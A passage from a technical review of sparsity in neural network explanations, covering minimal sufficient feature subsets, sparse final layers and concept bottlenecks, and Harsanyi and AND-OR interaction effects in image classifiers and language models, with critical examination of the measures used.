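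On ImageNet, the robust subsets averaged 0.46% of the image and kept the prediction 80.9% of the time, but accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. On film reviews, the subsets were much longer, with 29% of the text when a neutral mask token replaced the other words. When random words replaced them, the subsets contained 50% of the text, which is too much for a short explanation. Carter's backward search found smaller subsets on the same task, 22.6% of the text, that kept the prediction almost as often under the neutral mask. The trained network's clearest advantage is speed, since it gives its subset in about a thousandth of a second and the search took 15 seconds.

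### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Bassan and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest baseline sufficient reason for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A method that is fast for all such networks therefore probably doesn't exist, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The result also applies to SEV+, which requires finding the same minimum. The robust version is harder still (complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ), because checking even one candidate means considering every possible change to the other features. The probabilistic version is also thought to be harder than NP-complete problems, because checking a candidate means computing a probability over all those changes.

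Even approximating the smallest baseline subset is hard in the worst case. With n features, finding a baseline subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero. Keeping all the features is already within a factor of n, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee little improvement over that.

Practical networks may be easier than the worst case, but a large subset or a long counterfactual is still poor evidence that a decision is dense.

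The difficulty of finding an explanation also depends on the type of model and explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard to find even for a decision tree. The smallest set of features whose change can flip the prediction, which is related to SEV−, is easy to find for a tree but NP-hard to find for a neural network.

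Some researchers therefore pursue a weaker goal. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for robust subsets of features that would stop being robust if any single feature were removed. It uses a verifier, a program that proves that a network's prediction holds across a range of inputs. The resulting subset can depend heavily on the order in which the program tries to remove features.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines how feature interactions affect the computation needed to find the smallest robust subset of features. The models it studies add up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes only a few features as input. If each small network takes one feature, the number of verifier calls needed grows only in proportion to the size of the model. If the small networks take several features and overlap freely, the problem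 is as hard as for any neural network. It becomes manageable again when the overlaps connect features only within small, separate groups.

On German Credit, the exact method for such grouped models found subsets averaging 31.3% of the features, while two one-at-a-time searches found subsets averaging 66.3% and 54.8%. On HELOC, a set of home-loan data, the exact method's subsets averaged 21.1%, compared with 55.2% and 62.3% for the two searches. A quick search can make a decision look two or three times as dense as it is. All these subsets keep the decision the same only for changes of up to 0.1 in the other features.

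Even the smallest guaranteed explanation may be too long for a person to follow. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan approval that is certain only if six conditions hold. Two of them alone, a high income and a low debt ratio, might leave just a 2% chance of a different outcome. Koriche and colleagues fix the number of features in advance and look for the most reliable explanation of that length. They also give each feature a signed weight. An interest rate of 8% might consist of −3 points for low debt and +11 for a short credit history, so the explanation can include factors in the applicant's favour, which SEV+ leaves out. The exact problem is again intractable for neural networks, so the method minimises a related error that is easier to estimate from samples.

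### A sparse final layer on dense features

Another approach counts the features that the network computes from the pixels, rather than the pixels themselves. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, called deep features. The ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 deep features and 1,000 classes, so its final layer has about two million weights, nearly all non-zero.

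Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replace only that layer. They keep the rest of the trained network fixed, record the deep features for every training image, and rescale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then fit new weights β with a method from statistics, the elastic net, which minimises

prediction error + λ [(1 − α) ½ ‖β‖₂² + α ‖β‖₁]

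Here ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes and ‖β‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The ‖β‖₁ term sets some weights to exactly zero. For a numerical output with uncorrelated features and α = 1, it moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The squared term makes strongly correlated features enter the model together, instead of one being chosen arbitrarily.

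The fitting procedure starts with a penalty λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers λ in 100 steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. More features get nonzero weights as λ falls. Wong and colleagues then pick the sparsest resulting layer whose accuracy on held-out images is within 5% of the best.

On ImageNet, the sparse layer used 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell more on Places-10, a set of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%. Wong and colleagues split each ImageNet layer into its ten most heavily weighted features and the rest, to check whether those ten account for the predictions.

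| Final layer | All features | Top ten only | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

The top ten features nearly reproduce the sparse layer but leave out much of the dense one. The difference was larger in a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When limited to their top five features, the sparse layer was 90.4% accurate and the dense layer 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

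Wong and colleagues also tested whether sparsity helps people predict what a model will do. Online workers saw pictures of five features that a layer used for a class, with their weights but without the class name. They chose which of three photographs the model would match most strongly with that class. Across 1,000 tasks per layer, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is more direct evidence for the value of sparsity than any count of features, because it measures how well people can predict the model.

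Individual errors were often sparse too. Setting a single deep feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's mistakes on ImageNet.

The sparse layer explains a new model that shares its features with the original dense model, but some findings also apply to the original. In a classifier of toxic comments, the sparse layer suggested that words for religious and other identities counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, and the original dense model's 62.2% of the time.

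*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes the final layer sparser. The layer's features and weights cannot be negative, so a feature can support a class but cannot count directly against it. The layer is Bayesian, so it learns a probability distribution for each feature and weight instead of one value, and the spread of its predictions measures their uncertainty. It also subtracts a constant from the weight parameters and applies ReLU, which sets small weights to zero.

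On ImageNet, this layer reached 75.7% accuracy at a sparsity of 0.0024, which is the share of final-layer weights above 0.00001. With 2,048 features, that would mean about five weights per class, compared with the 20 to 30 that Wong and colleagues used. The two accuracies come from different base networks, but Hu and colleagues also ran both methods on the same features, and theirs was generally more accurate at equal sparsity. As evidence that the features are easier to interpret, they give example pictures and a statistical score for how much each feature adds to the others, which is weaker evidence than a test with people.

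Both methods are sparse in only one layer. Each of the five or 25 features is still computed by a dense network from the whole image and may respond to several unrelated things. Wong and colleagues mainly show pictures of features from networks trained to resist adversarial changes, because those from standard networks are often hard to make out. Later researchers have looked for clearer features with sparse autoencoders or trained networks with sparse weights in every layer.

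### Counting concepts in bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models try to give the features meaning by basing each answer on named concepts, such as "has wings". The same elastic net can make their final layer sparse. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses Wong and colleagues' solver and keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) turns this into a standard measure, the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC):

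NEC = non-zero weights in the final layer / number of classes

The measure exists because a model can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. At a high NEC, a concept layer with random weights reached nearly the best accuracy, since enough random mixtures of the underlying features preserve most of their information. When the researchers lowered the NEC, the random concepts' accuracy dropped quickly. A low NEC therefore makes it harder for a model to be accurate with meaningless concepts.

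NEC counts concepts per class, but a single decision may use far fewer. It also limits how many concepts a model with few classes can use. At an NEC of 5, a two-class model can use at most ten. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) proposes the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), the average number needed to account for a chosen share of a decision, such as 95%. NCC is closer to decision sparsity than NEC is. Suppose a class has weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the four concepts have values of 1, 0, 0.05 and 0 on some image, so their contributions are 2, 0, 0.05 and 0. All four weights count towards NEC, but the first concept supplies 98% of the total, so this decision needs only one concept to reach 95%.

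Other models directly limit the concepts used for each input. *Clarity* (2026) gives every concept a gate and counts the concept as active if its gate is above a threshold. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) penalises the number of concepts used per image. Sparse weights made its classifier rely too heavily on a single concept, so the researchers randomly switched concepts off during training. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a classifier that can stop after any number of concepts and uses more for hard inputs than for easy ones. On six image and two text datasets, it was at least as accurate as the model it learned from and used about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods.

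A short list of named concepts can still mislead if their values carry extra information. For example, a value of 0.37 for the concept "has wings" may encode something unrelated to wings. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image, so a model that relies on their meaning should fall to chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The label-free model leaked strongly because its concepts take continuous values, which the final layer can use to predict the class.

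## Concepts as interactions between inputs

Ren and colleagues start from the outputs of an ordinary trained network, without the list of named concepts that a concept bottleneck model needs. They treat a group of inputs as a concept when the group has an effect on the output that its smaller parts cannot account for. They report that a few such groups are usually enough to reproduce the network's output for an input and for every masked version of it. This is a broader claim than a low SEV, because the interactions have to account for the size of the output at all 2ⁿ corners of the hypercube, not just for one decision.

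### The Harsanyi dividend

The definition requires an output that is a single number. For a classifier, Ren and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to that class. Let v(x_T) be this output when every input outside the set T is masked. The effect of a set S is then

I(S) = the sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T)

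where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sign is positive for S itself and alternates as T gets smaller. For a single input, the formula gives v({1}) − v(∅), the change when that input appears alone. For a pair, it gives

I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

which is what the two inputs add together beyond what each adds alone. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the quantity in 1963 to study groups of players in cooperative games, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend.

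A function of three inputs shows how the formula works.

| Inputs present | Output v | Effect I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 − (1 + 1 + 2) + (1 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 0 |

Only two of the seven possible effects are non-zero. Input 1 adds 1 by itself, and inputs 2 and 3 add 2 only when both are present. These two effects reproduce all eight outputs.

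Real networks give less tidy numbers. Ren and colleagues computed the effects of three words in "he is just not very smart" for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Words | Effect on the positive score |
|---|---|
| not, smart | −13.481 |
| not, very | −12.826 |
| smart | 6.568 |
| very, smart | 3.720 |
| not | 0.939 |
| not, very, smart | 0.837 |
| very | −0.197 |

If only "very smart" is visible, the score is about 10.1 above its fully masked value. Adding "not" introduces four more effects and lowers the score to about 14.4 below the fully masked value. Most of the negation comes from the pairs that contain "not", since the word has little effect alone. The effects also depend on word order. The set "just", "not", "very" and "smart" has an effect of −0.715 in "it's just not very smart" and 3.563 in "it's not just very smart".

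SHAP estimates the Shapley value, which splits each interaction's dividend equally among its members. In the three-input example, input 1 gets 1, and inputs 2 and 3 each get half of 2, so all three receive the same credit. The dividends show that input 1 acts alone and the other two act only as a pair, but the Shapley values do not.

### An exact match that holds for any function

Adding up the effects of all the sets inside T always gives back the output for T:

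v(x_T) = the sum of I(S) over every subset S of T

Replacing each I(S) by its definition shows why. The output for any smaller set L then appears once for every S that contains L and lies within T. Half of these terms have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so they cancel, and only v(x_T) remains. The dividends are also the only numbers with this property, because the equations fix the effects of single inputs first, then those of pairs, and so on up to the full set.

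This argument holds for any table of 2ⁿ numbers, even random ones, because the dividends are another way of writing the same table. Ren and colleagues nevertheless present the match as evidence that their explanation is faithful. They define unfaithfulness as the average squared difference between the network's output and the sum of the effects, taken over all masked versions of the input. For a five-layer network trained on television news data, their method scores 0.0000000000094, compared with 125.5 for Shapley values and 6,231.2 for an older measure called the Shapley interaction index. Their method's score is rounding error around an exact zero, and it would be just as small for a network with no sparse concepts.

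The comparison is also uneven. Shapley values give one number per input, so they cannot match an arbitrary table of 2ⁿ outputs. The Shapley interaction index counts the same effect in several sets, so its values are not suitable for adding up to an output. In the three-input example, it gives 1 to input 2, 1 to input 3 and 2 to the pair. These add up to 4, but the output for the pair is 2.

Ren and colleagues also tested the method on functions with known interactions, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆ with inputs of 0 or 1. It found the right groups every time, which the algebra guarantees because each product is itself an interaction. A more informative test used networks trained to imitate rules made of ANDs and ORs. The strongest interactions in these networks overlapped with the groups in the rules by 97% and 98%, compared with 87% and 90% for the Shapley interaction index. The dividends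 can therefore recover a simple rule from a network that has learned one, but these tests don't show whether networks trained on ordinary data follow such simple rules.

Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that interaction effects might be only a mathematical transformation whose terms add up to the network's output. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) adds that no theory guarantees that these interactions match the concepts people use.

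The claim that a short list of effects almost reproduces the outputs can be false, and it is false for random outputs. If each output is an independent random number with variance σ², the effect of a set of k inputs is a sum of 2ᵏ such numbers with plus or minus signs, so its variance is 2ᵏσ². With ten inputs, most of the 1,023 effects would then exceed 5% of the largest one. A list of only a few dozen salient interactions is therefore a real finding about a network's outputs, unless the counting method itself makes the list short.

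### Inputs that can replace one another

Harsanyi dividends are AND interactions, because each one applies only when every input in its set is present. Describing inputs that can substitute for one another can therefore take many of them. Suppose the output is 1 if any of three inputs is present, and 0 otherwise. Each single input has an effect of 1. Each pair has an effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which corrects for double counting. The three together have an effect of 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1, which adds back what the pairs over-subtract. Describing this rule takes all seven AND effects, and the same rule for ten inputs takes all 1,023.

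Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore add OR interactions, which contribute their effect when at least one member is present. Their example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing". Either word makes the review negative, so the effect disappears only if both words are missing. The formula is

I_or(S) = −(the sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x without T))

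where "x without T" is the input with only the members of T masked. For the rule above, the full set of three has an OR effect of −(−1 + 3 − 3 + 0) = 1, and all the other OR effects are zero. One term replaces seven.

As Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. OR interactions therefore need extra effects to describe an AND, just as AND interactions need extra effects to describe an OR. The first three-input example needs only two AND effects, but four OR effects: 1 for input 1, 2 for input 2, 2 for input 3, and −2 for inputs 2 and 3 together. Whether a function looks sparse thus depends on which kind of interaction is used to describe it.

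### Splitting the output between AND and OR

A network may use both kinds, so Li and Zhang's method divides each output into two parts and describes one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions:

v_and(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) − γ_T

There is one number γ_T for each masked version, and the two parts add up to the original output whatever values these numbers take. The method chooses the values that minimise the sum of the magnitudes of all the AND and OR effects. This is the same kind of penalty as the ‖β‖₁ term in the elastic net (called LASSO when used alone), and it pushes many effects to zero.

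For the rule "any of three inputs gives 1", setting every γ_T to zero splits the output equally between the AND and OR parts. The seven AND effects and the single OR effect then each have magnitude ½, for a total of 4. Setting γ_T to −½ v(x_T) moves everything to the OR part and reduces the total to 1. No split can give a smaller total, because the effects have to add up to the output of 1 when all three inputs are present.

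The method usually also permits a small error to allow for noise in the outputs. The technical note suggests a limit of 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full input and the fully masked input. By the formula for random numbers, the noise in the effect of a ten-input set has 1,024 times the variance of the noise in the outputs, so slight irregularities can produce large, meaningless high-order interactions. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes the same noise correction, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) still uses essentially the same split and penalty.

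### How many interactions networks use

Ren and colleagues computed plain AND effects for many small and medium-sized networks. The data included census records, bicycle hire, television news, film reviews, sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and handwritten digits. A few effects were large and most were close to zero. They estimated that 10 to 100 effects were needed to approximate the output of most networks.

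How sparse that is depends on the number of possible interactions. The networks in their main comparison had between 8 and 12 input variables, which allow 256 to 4,096 sets of variables. Ten out of 4,096 is about 0.2%, while 100 out of 256 is 39%. Li and Zhang found a similar range, about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, in networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, using 5% of the largest effect as the threshold.

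To judge how much a list of retained interactions explains, Ren and colleagues divide the total magnitude of their effects by that same total plus the magnitude of the unexplained output:

R = Σ|I(S)| / (Σ|I(S)| + |unexplained output|)

The ratio was 99.1% for one grammatical sentence, 95.8% for a film review and 98.1% for an image of the digit 4. But large effects that cancel each other increase the ratio without improving the prediction, so it can be high even when the explanation is poor. Suppose the retained effects are 10 and −9, which predict an output of 1, and the true output is 2. The ratio is 19/20, or 95%, even though the prediction is half the true value. The ratio also uses only the unmasked input, whereas the claim is about all the masked versions.

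Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) use a better test in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, published in August 2026. They measured AND and OR interactions in three groups of models:

- four image classifiers, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs
- language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 sentences about subjects such as public health and global trade
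- PointNet, which classifies objects from points in three-dimensional space, on motorbikes

The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. With ten input variables there are 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, so about 0.5% to 4% are salient. PointNet had nine variables, so its total is 1,024. The counts stayed fairly stable as the models grew. Ren and colleagues had similarly found that adding layers and parameters to much smaller networks did not always produce a more complex set of interactions. The number of salient interactions evidently does not depend on the number of weights, which is consistent with the idea that a dense network can have sparse concepts.

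Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 largest effects for each input and used them to predict the output for every masked version. On average, the predictions reproduced 99.7% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.997), with a typical error of about 5% of the outputs' standard deviation. With ten variables, this meant predicting 1,024 outputs from 100 effects and one added constant. If the outputs were random, no set of 100 effects could predict them nearly this well.

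This result is the strongest evidence that a short list of effects nearly suffices, but the list includes more effects than were counted as salient. In the model with the fewest salient interactions, about 90 of the 100 retained effects were below the threshold. A high R² also doesn't show that groups of inputs matter, because a network that adds up separate contributions from ten inputs would have an R² of 1 with ten single-input effects.

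*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the largest 3% or 5% of interactions closely matched language models' outputs on masked questions. That can still be far more interactions than a person can consider at once. One of the paper's examples has 13 words in the question and its answer options, which allow 16,384 interactions, and 3% of those is about 490.

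### Adversarial training

Ren and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes interactions sparser. This method trains a network on inputs that an algorithm has changed slightly to cause errors, so the network learns to resist such changes. In their tests on tabular data, the algorithm could change each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. Networks trained this way needed fewer interactions than normally trained ones to reach the same explained ratio.

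Some of the sparser networks were worse at their task. On the television news data, the accuracy of a two-layer network fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, although two deeper networks improved by about half a percentage point and one percentage point. All three networks lost accuracy on the census data, by between 1.2 and 4.1 percentage points, and both networks tested on bicycle hire made larger errors. A network that resists small changes may have sparser interactions partly because it no longer uses some of the finer patterns in the data.

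### The And-Or graph

A list of 50 interactions is still hard to read, so Ren and colleagues redraw it as an And-Or graph. The inputs are at the bottom, each AND interaction is a node above them, and a node at the top adds up the effects. They call the top node an OR node, but it is unrelated to OR interactions.

The graph becomes simpler when several interactions share the same inputs. If one interaction consists of inputs 4, 5 and 6 and another of inputs 1, 2, 5 and 6, the graph can group inputs 5 and 6 into one unit, β, and inputs 1 and 2 into another, α. The interactions then become {4, β} and {α, β}, with four entries instead of seven. The new units must also be defined, so they save space only if enough interactions use them. The algorithm repeatedly adds the unit that most reduces the total description length per input, until no shared unit reduces it further.

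Such graphs can help find the cause of a mistake. When a network wrongly rejected a grammatical sentence, Ren and colleagues found that the words "John placed" had an effect of −3.92. The network had apparently treated them as a sign of bad grammar regardless of the rest of the sentence. The graph makes the explanation easier to read but does not change the number of interactions or their effects, so it is not further evidence that the network is sparse.

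### Thresholds and output scales

The number of salient interactions depends on the threshold. In the table for "not very smart", six of the seven effects exceed 5% of the largest, but only four exceed 10%. The studies also set their thresholds differently, so their counts are not directly comparable. Li and Zhang use 5% of the largest effect for the input. Zhang and colleagues use 2% of the average difference between a model's outputs for full and fully masked inputs. Qin and colleagues rescale the effects so that the largest has a magnitude of 1, then use a threshold of 0.1.

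A threshold based on the largest effect can also exclude many small effects with a large total. If one effect is 100 and fifty others are 4 each, only the first is salient, although the others total 200. A count of salient interactions is therefore convincing only alongside a test of how well those interactions predict the outputs.

The number of interactions also depends on which output is measured. Suppose two inputs each add 2 to the log odds of a class, starting from zero. In log odds, each input has an effect of 2 and the pair has no further effect. If the output is the probability instead, it rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either input and to 0.98 with both, so the pair has an effect of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The same network therefore has two interactions when the output is log odds and three when it is probability.

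### The choice of baseline

Baselines affect the number of interactions even in a simple function. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With baselines of zero, the output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the pair is the only interaction. With baselines of 0.5, the output is 0.25 when both inputs are masked, 0.5 when one is present and 1 when both are present. Each input alone now has an effect of 0.25, as does the pair, which makes three interactions instead of one.

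This is why Ren and colleagues can get sparser results by adjusting their baselines. The match stays exact however the baselines change, so the adjustment has no visible drawback. But it needs a limit, because for a single input the sparsest choice would be to set every baseline equal to the input. Masking would then change nothing, and every effect would be zero. For the tabular data, the limit is about a tenth of a standard deviation from the variable's mean.

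Even within this narrow range, the adjusted baselines usually gave fewer strong effects than the means did on 20 examples from the television news data. The number of interactions needed to explain 70% of the effects also fell as the adjustment proceeded. As with SEV, a fair comparison of two networks needs a fixed rule for choosing baselines, preferably one that does not aim for sparsity.

### About ten chosen variables

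Calculating the interactions exactly requires running the network once on every masked version of the input, which means more than 33 million runs for the 25 blocks of a five-by-five grid. Researchers therefore choose a small number of variables, and methods for inputs with hundreds of variables have to find the interactions without trying every mask.

For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer's activations into such a grid and select the ten blocks with the highest average activation. The other 15 blocks always stay visible. For text, they select ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. For motorbikes, they use nine labelled parts, such as the seat and the front wheel. Ren and colleagues manually divide each handwritten digit into eight connected parts.

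Grouping inputs into one variable can hide the interactions between them. If "take it easy" counts as one variable, the joint effect of its three words becomes the effect of a single input. The same happens to the pixels in an image block, so a network could combine thousands of pixels in complicated ways and still have only a few interactions among ten large blocks.

Inputs that always stay visible also change the measured interactions. In the first three-input example, suppose input 3 is never masked. The output is then 0 when inputs 1 and 2 are both masked, 1 when only input 2 is masked, 2 when only input 1 is masked, and 3 when neither is. Input 2 now appears to add 2 by itself, although it has no effect without input 3. In general, the measured effect of a set of inputs includes all its members' interactions with the inputs that stay visible, so a measured interaction can involve far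 more inputs than its order suggests. The ten-variable results therefore show that networks respond sparsely to the removal of a few large parts, but not that they combine all the raw inputs sparsely.

### A method that rewards sparsity

The AND-OR method has twice as many effects as outputs, so ten variables give 2,048 effects for 1,024 outputs. The method uses this extra freedom to make the description sparse. For any function, at least half of the effects can be zero, because the method can put the whole output into the AND part and leave every OR effect at zero. It also permits some error, which makes a sparse description easier to achieve. A chart in which most effects are near zero is therefore less surprising than it looks.

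This freedom does not account for the whole result. The 10 to 79 salient effects are far fewer than the 1,024 that are enough for any function, and such a short list could not accurately match random outputs. Sparse interactions also appear without the method. Ren and colleagues used plain AND effects and deliberately removed only the weak ones, without fitting new values to the outputs. Chen and colleagues plotted plain AND effects beside AND-OR effects for language models and digit classifiers, and found that most interactions were negligible in both cases.

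A harder problem is that the sparsest list may not be unique. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function of five binary inputs that adds three AND terms to "input 4 or input 5". The function has four terms if OR interactions are allowed and six if they aren't, because "4 or 5" becomes input 4 plus input 5 minus the AND of the two. Both descriptions are exact. The penalty favours the shorter one here, but in a real network many splits between AND and OR terms may be almost equally good.

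The same researchers ran the method twice on one sentence and one language model, BERT, changing only the starting values of γ. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions of each kind were the same in both runs. The penalty has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so the difference suggests that many splits are nearly tied or that the optimisation stopped early. A single input's AND and OR effects are interchangeable, which is one source of ties.

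Two lists can therefore be equally short and accurate while containing mostly different groups of words. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR interactions are just one possible way to represent what a network does. Chen and colleagues try to narrow the choice by favouring interactions that several networks trained for the same task share.

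## Whether interactions are shared across inputs and models

A short list of interactions that reproduces a network's outputs for one photograph may apply only to that photograph. There would be little reason to call the interactions concepts if another photograph of the same kind of object gave a completely different list. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang therefore set four tests. Each input should have few salient interactions. The same interactions should appear on other inputs of the same class, and in other networks trained for the same task. Each interaction should also push consistently towards or away from the class. The 20 to 80 salient interactions per input are few enough to pass the first test, at least with the thresholds and baselines used.

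### The same interactions on different inputs

To test transfer between inputs, Li and Zhang find the salient interactions on many inputs of one class and put the k most frequent into a dictionary. They then measure how much of each input's list the dictionary covers:

ρ(k) = the average of |D ∩ Ω| / |Ω| over all inputs

where D is the dictionary and Ω is the set of salient interactions on one input. If an input has 20 salient interactions and 15 of them are in the dictionary, its coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 10% of the largest effect, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80%. At the more common threshold of 5%, similar coverage took 40 to 150 interactions.

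Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 50 photographs of people with eyeglasses, from the CelebA dataset, and on 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a dataset of 3D shapes. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions on the faces and 68.7% of those on the motorbikes. Each face or motorbike had nine parts, which allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 10%.

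A random dictionary is an easy standard to beat, though. Nine parts form only 9 single-part groups and 36 pairs, which gives 90 AND and OR interactions, so a dictionary of 100 can hold them all. A network that relied mostly on single parts and pairs would therefore score well even if it used a different selection of them on every face. Comparing the dictionary with random groups of the same sizes would help show whether high coverage comes from shared interactions or just from reliance on small groups. The researchers also appear to build the dictionary from the same inputs they use to measure its coverage, which makes high coverage easier to reach, especially with only 50 faces.

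### The same interactions in different networks

For two networks and one input, Li and Zhang calculate the share of the first network's salient interactions that are also salient in the second, |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|. They raise the first network's salience threshold in steps but keep the second's at 5%. The table gives the results for pairs of image classifiers that pick out the handwritten digit 3.

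| Threshold in the first network | Shared, VGG-13 pair | Shared, VGG-16 pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the largest effect | 61% | 56% |
| 10% | 77% | 71% |
| 20% | 91% | 88% |
| 30% | 95% | 96% |

Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5%. The last row shows that the strongest interactions in one network nearly always pass a low threshold in the other, but about four in ten do not pass when the thresholds are equal. Adversarial training slightly raised the overlap at equal thresholds, to 66% and 62%.

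Such an overlap is evidence that the networks respond similarly to missing parts of an input, but it doesn't establish that their internal calculations are similar. Interactions are another way of writing a network's outputs on masked inputs, so two networks with the same outputs on every masked version of an input have the same AND interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently. The overlap is still informative, because training does not directly force networks to agree about a digit with half its strokes missing.

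### Consistent effects within a class

The last test counts the inputs of one class on which an interaction is salient and positive (m₊) or salient and negative (m₋):

β = max(m₊, m₋) / (m₊ + m₋)

An interaction that is positive on eight inputs and negative on two scores 0.8, and the average in Li and Zhang's experiments was usually above that. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but rare interactions tend to score high by chance. An interaction that is salient on only one input always scores 1, and one with random signs on two or three inputs scores 0.75 on average. Li and Zhang reduce this problem by giving frequent interactions more weight.

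They call the measure discrimination power, but it uses only inputs from one class. An interaction that raised the "motorbike" score equally on motorbikes and bicycles would get the maximum value of 1. The measure therefore tests whether an effect is consistent within a class, which is necessary for telling classes apart but not sufficient.

### Networks that fail the tests

Li and Zhang also looked for cases in which networks do not learn transferable interactions. They used a dataset for locating a person from wireless signal strengths, and gave some training examples random labels. As the share of random labels grew, dictionaries covered less and the signs of the effects became less consistent. Adding noise to the signal strengths had a similar result.

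These failures make the transfer tests more convincing, because they show that the tests can distinguish a network that has learned recurring patterns from one that has memorised wrong labels. The interactions add up to the network's output in every case, so that exact match cannot be used to tell the two apart.

In a third case, Li and Zhang coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, then trained networks to tell the two apart. The networks were 100% accurate, but interactions between several image parts made up little of the total effect because colour alone was enough. So a network can have a short list of interactions simply because its task is easy.

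### What language models share

Language models provide a harder test because different companies train them on different data. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. The models mostly shared interactions of one or two words or phrases, and there were too few interactions of eight to ten words or phrases to judge. For each prompt, they chose a next word that both models ranked first, so the results describe only cases in which the models already agreed.

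Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, extended the comparison to 15 open models, using financial texts and WikiText, a standard language-modelling dataset. They selected ten words from each prompt. On average, a model shared between 2 and 22 interactions with its partner, while 58 to 78 were its own. The shared interactions involved fewer words and had stronger effects. To measure how much they contributed to a prediction, the researchers calculated

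κ = |V_shared| / (|V_shared| + |V_other|)

where each V is the sum of the effects in that group. The value was between 61% and 77% for pairs of relatively advanced models, including pairs from different families. It was lower for older models such as BERT-Large and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of interactions.

The measure makes the shared interactions look more dominant than they are. Suppose they add 3 to the output, while two other interactions have effects of 10 and −9. The other two sum to 1, so κ is 75%, although the shared interactions make up only 3 of the 22 units of total absolute effect. The two large effects nearly cancel only when every word is present. Masking a word that belongs only to the interaction with effect 10 would lower the output by 10. Lou and colleagues compare the cancelling interactions to noise,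 but describing the model's outputs on masked prompts still requires them.

The older and newer models also differ in several ways besides age. BERT-Large learned to fill in missing words, while most of the newer models learned to continue a text. The distilled DeepSeek model is built on a Llama model, so its similarity to LLaMA3-8B is not surprising.

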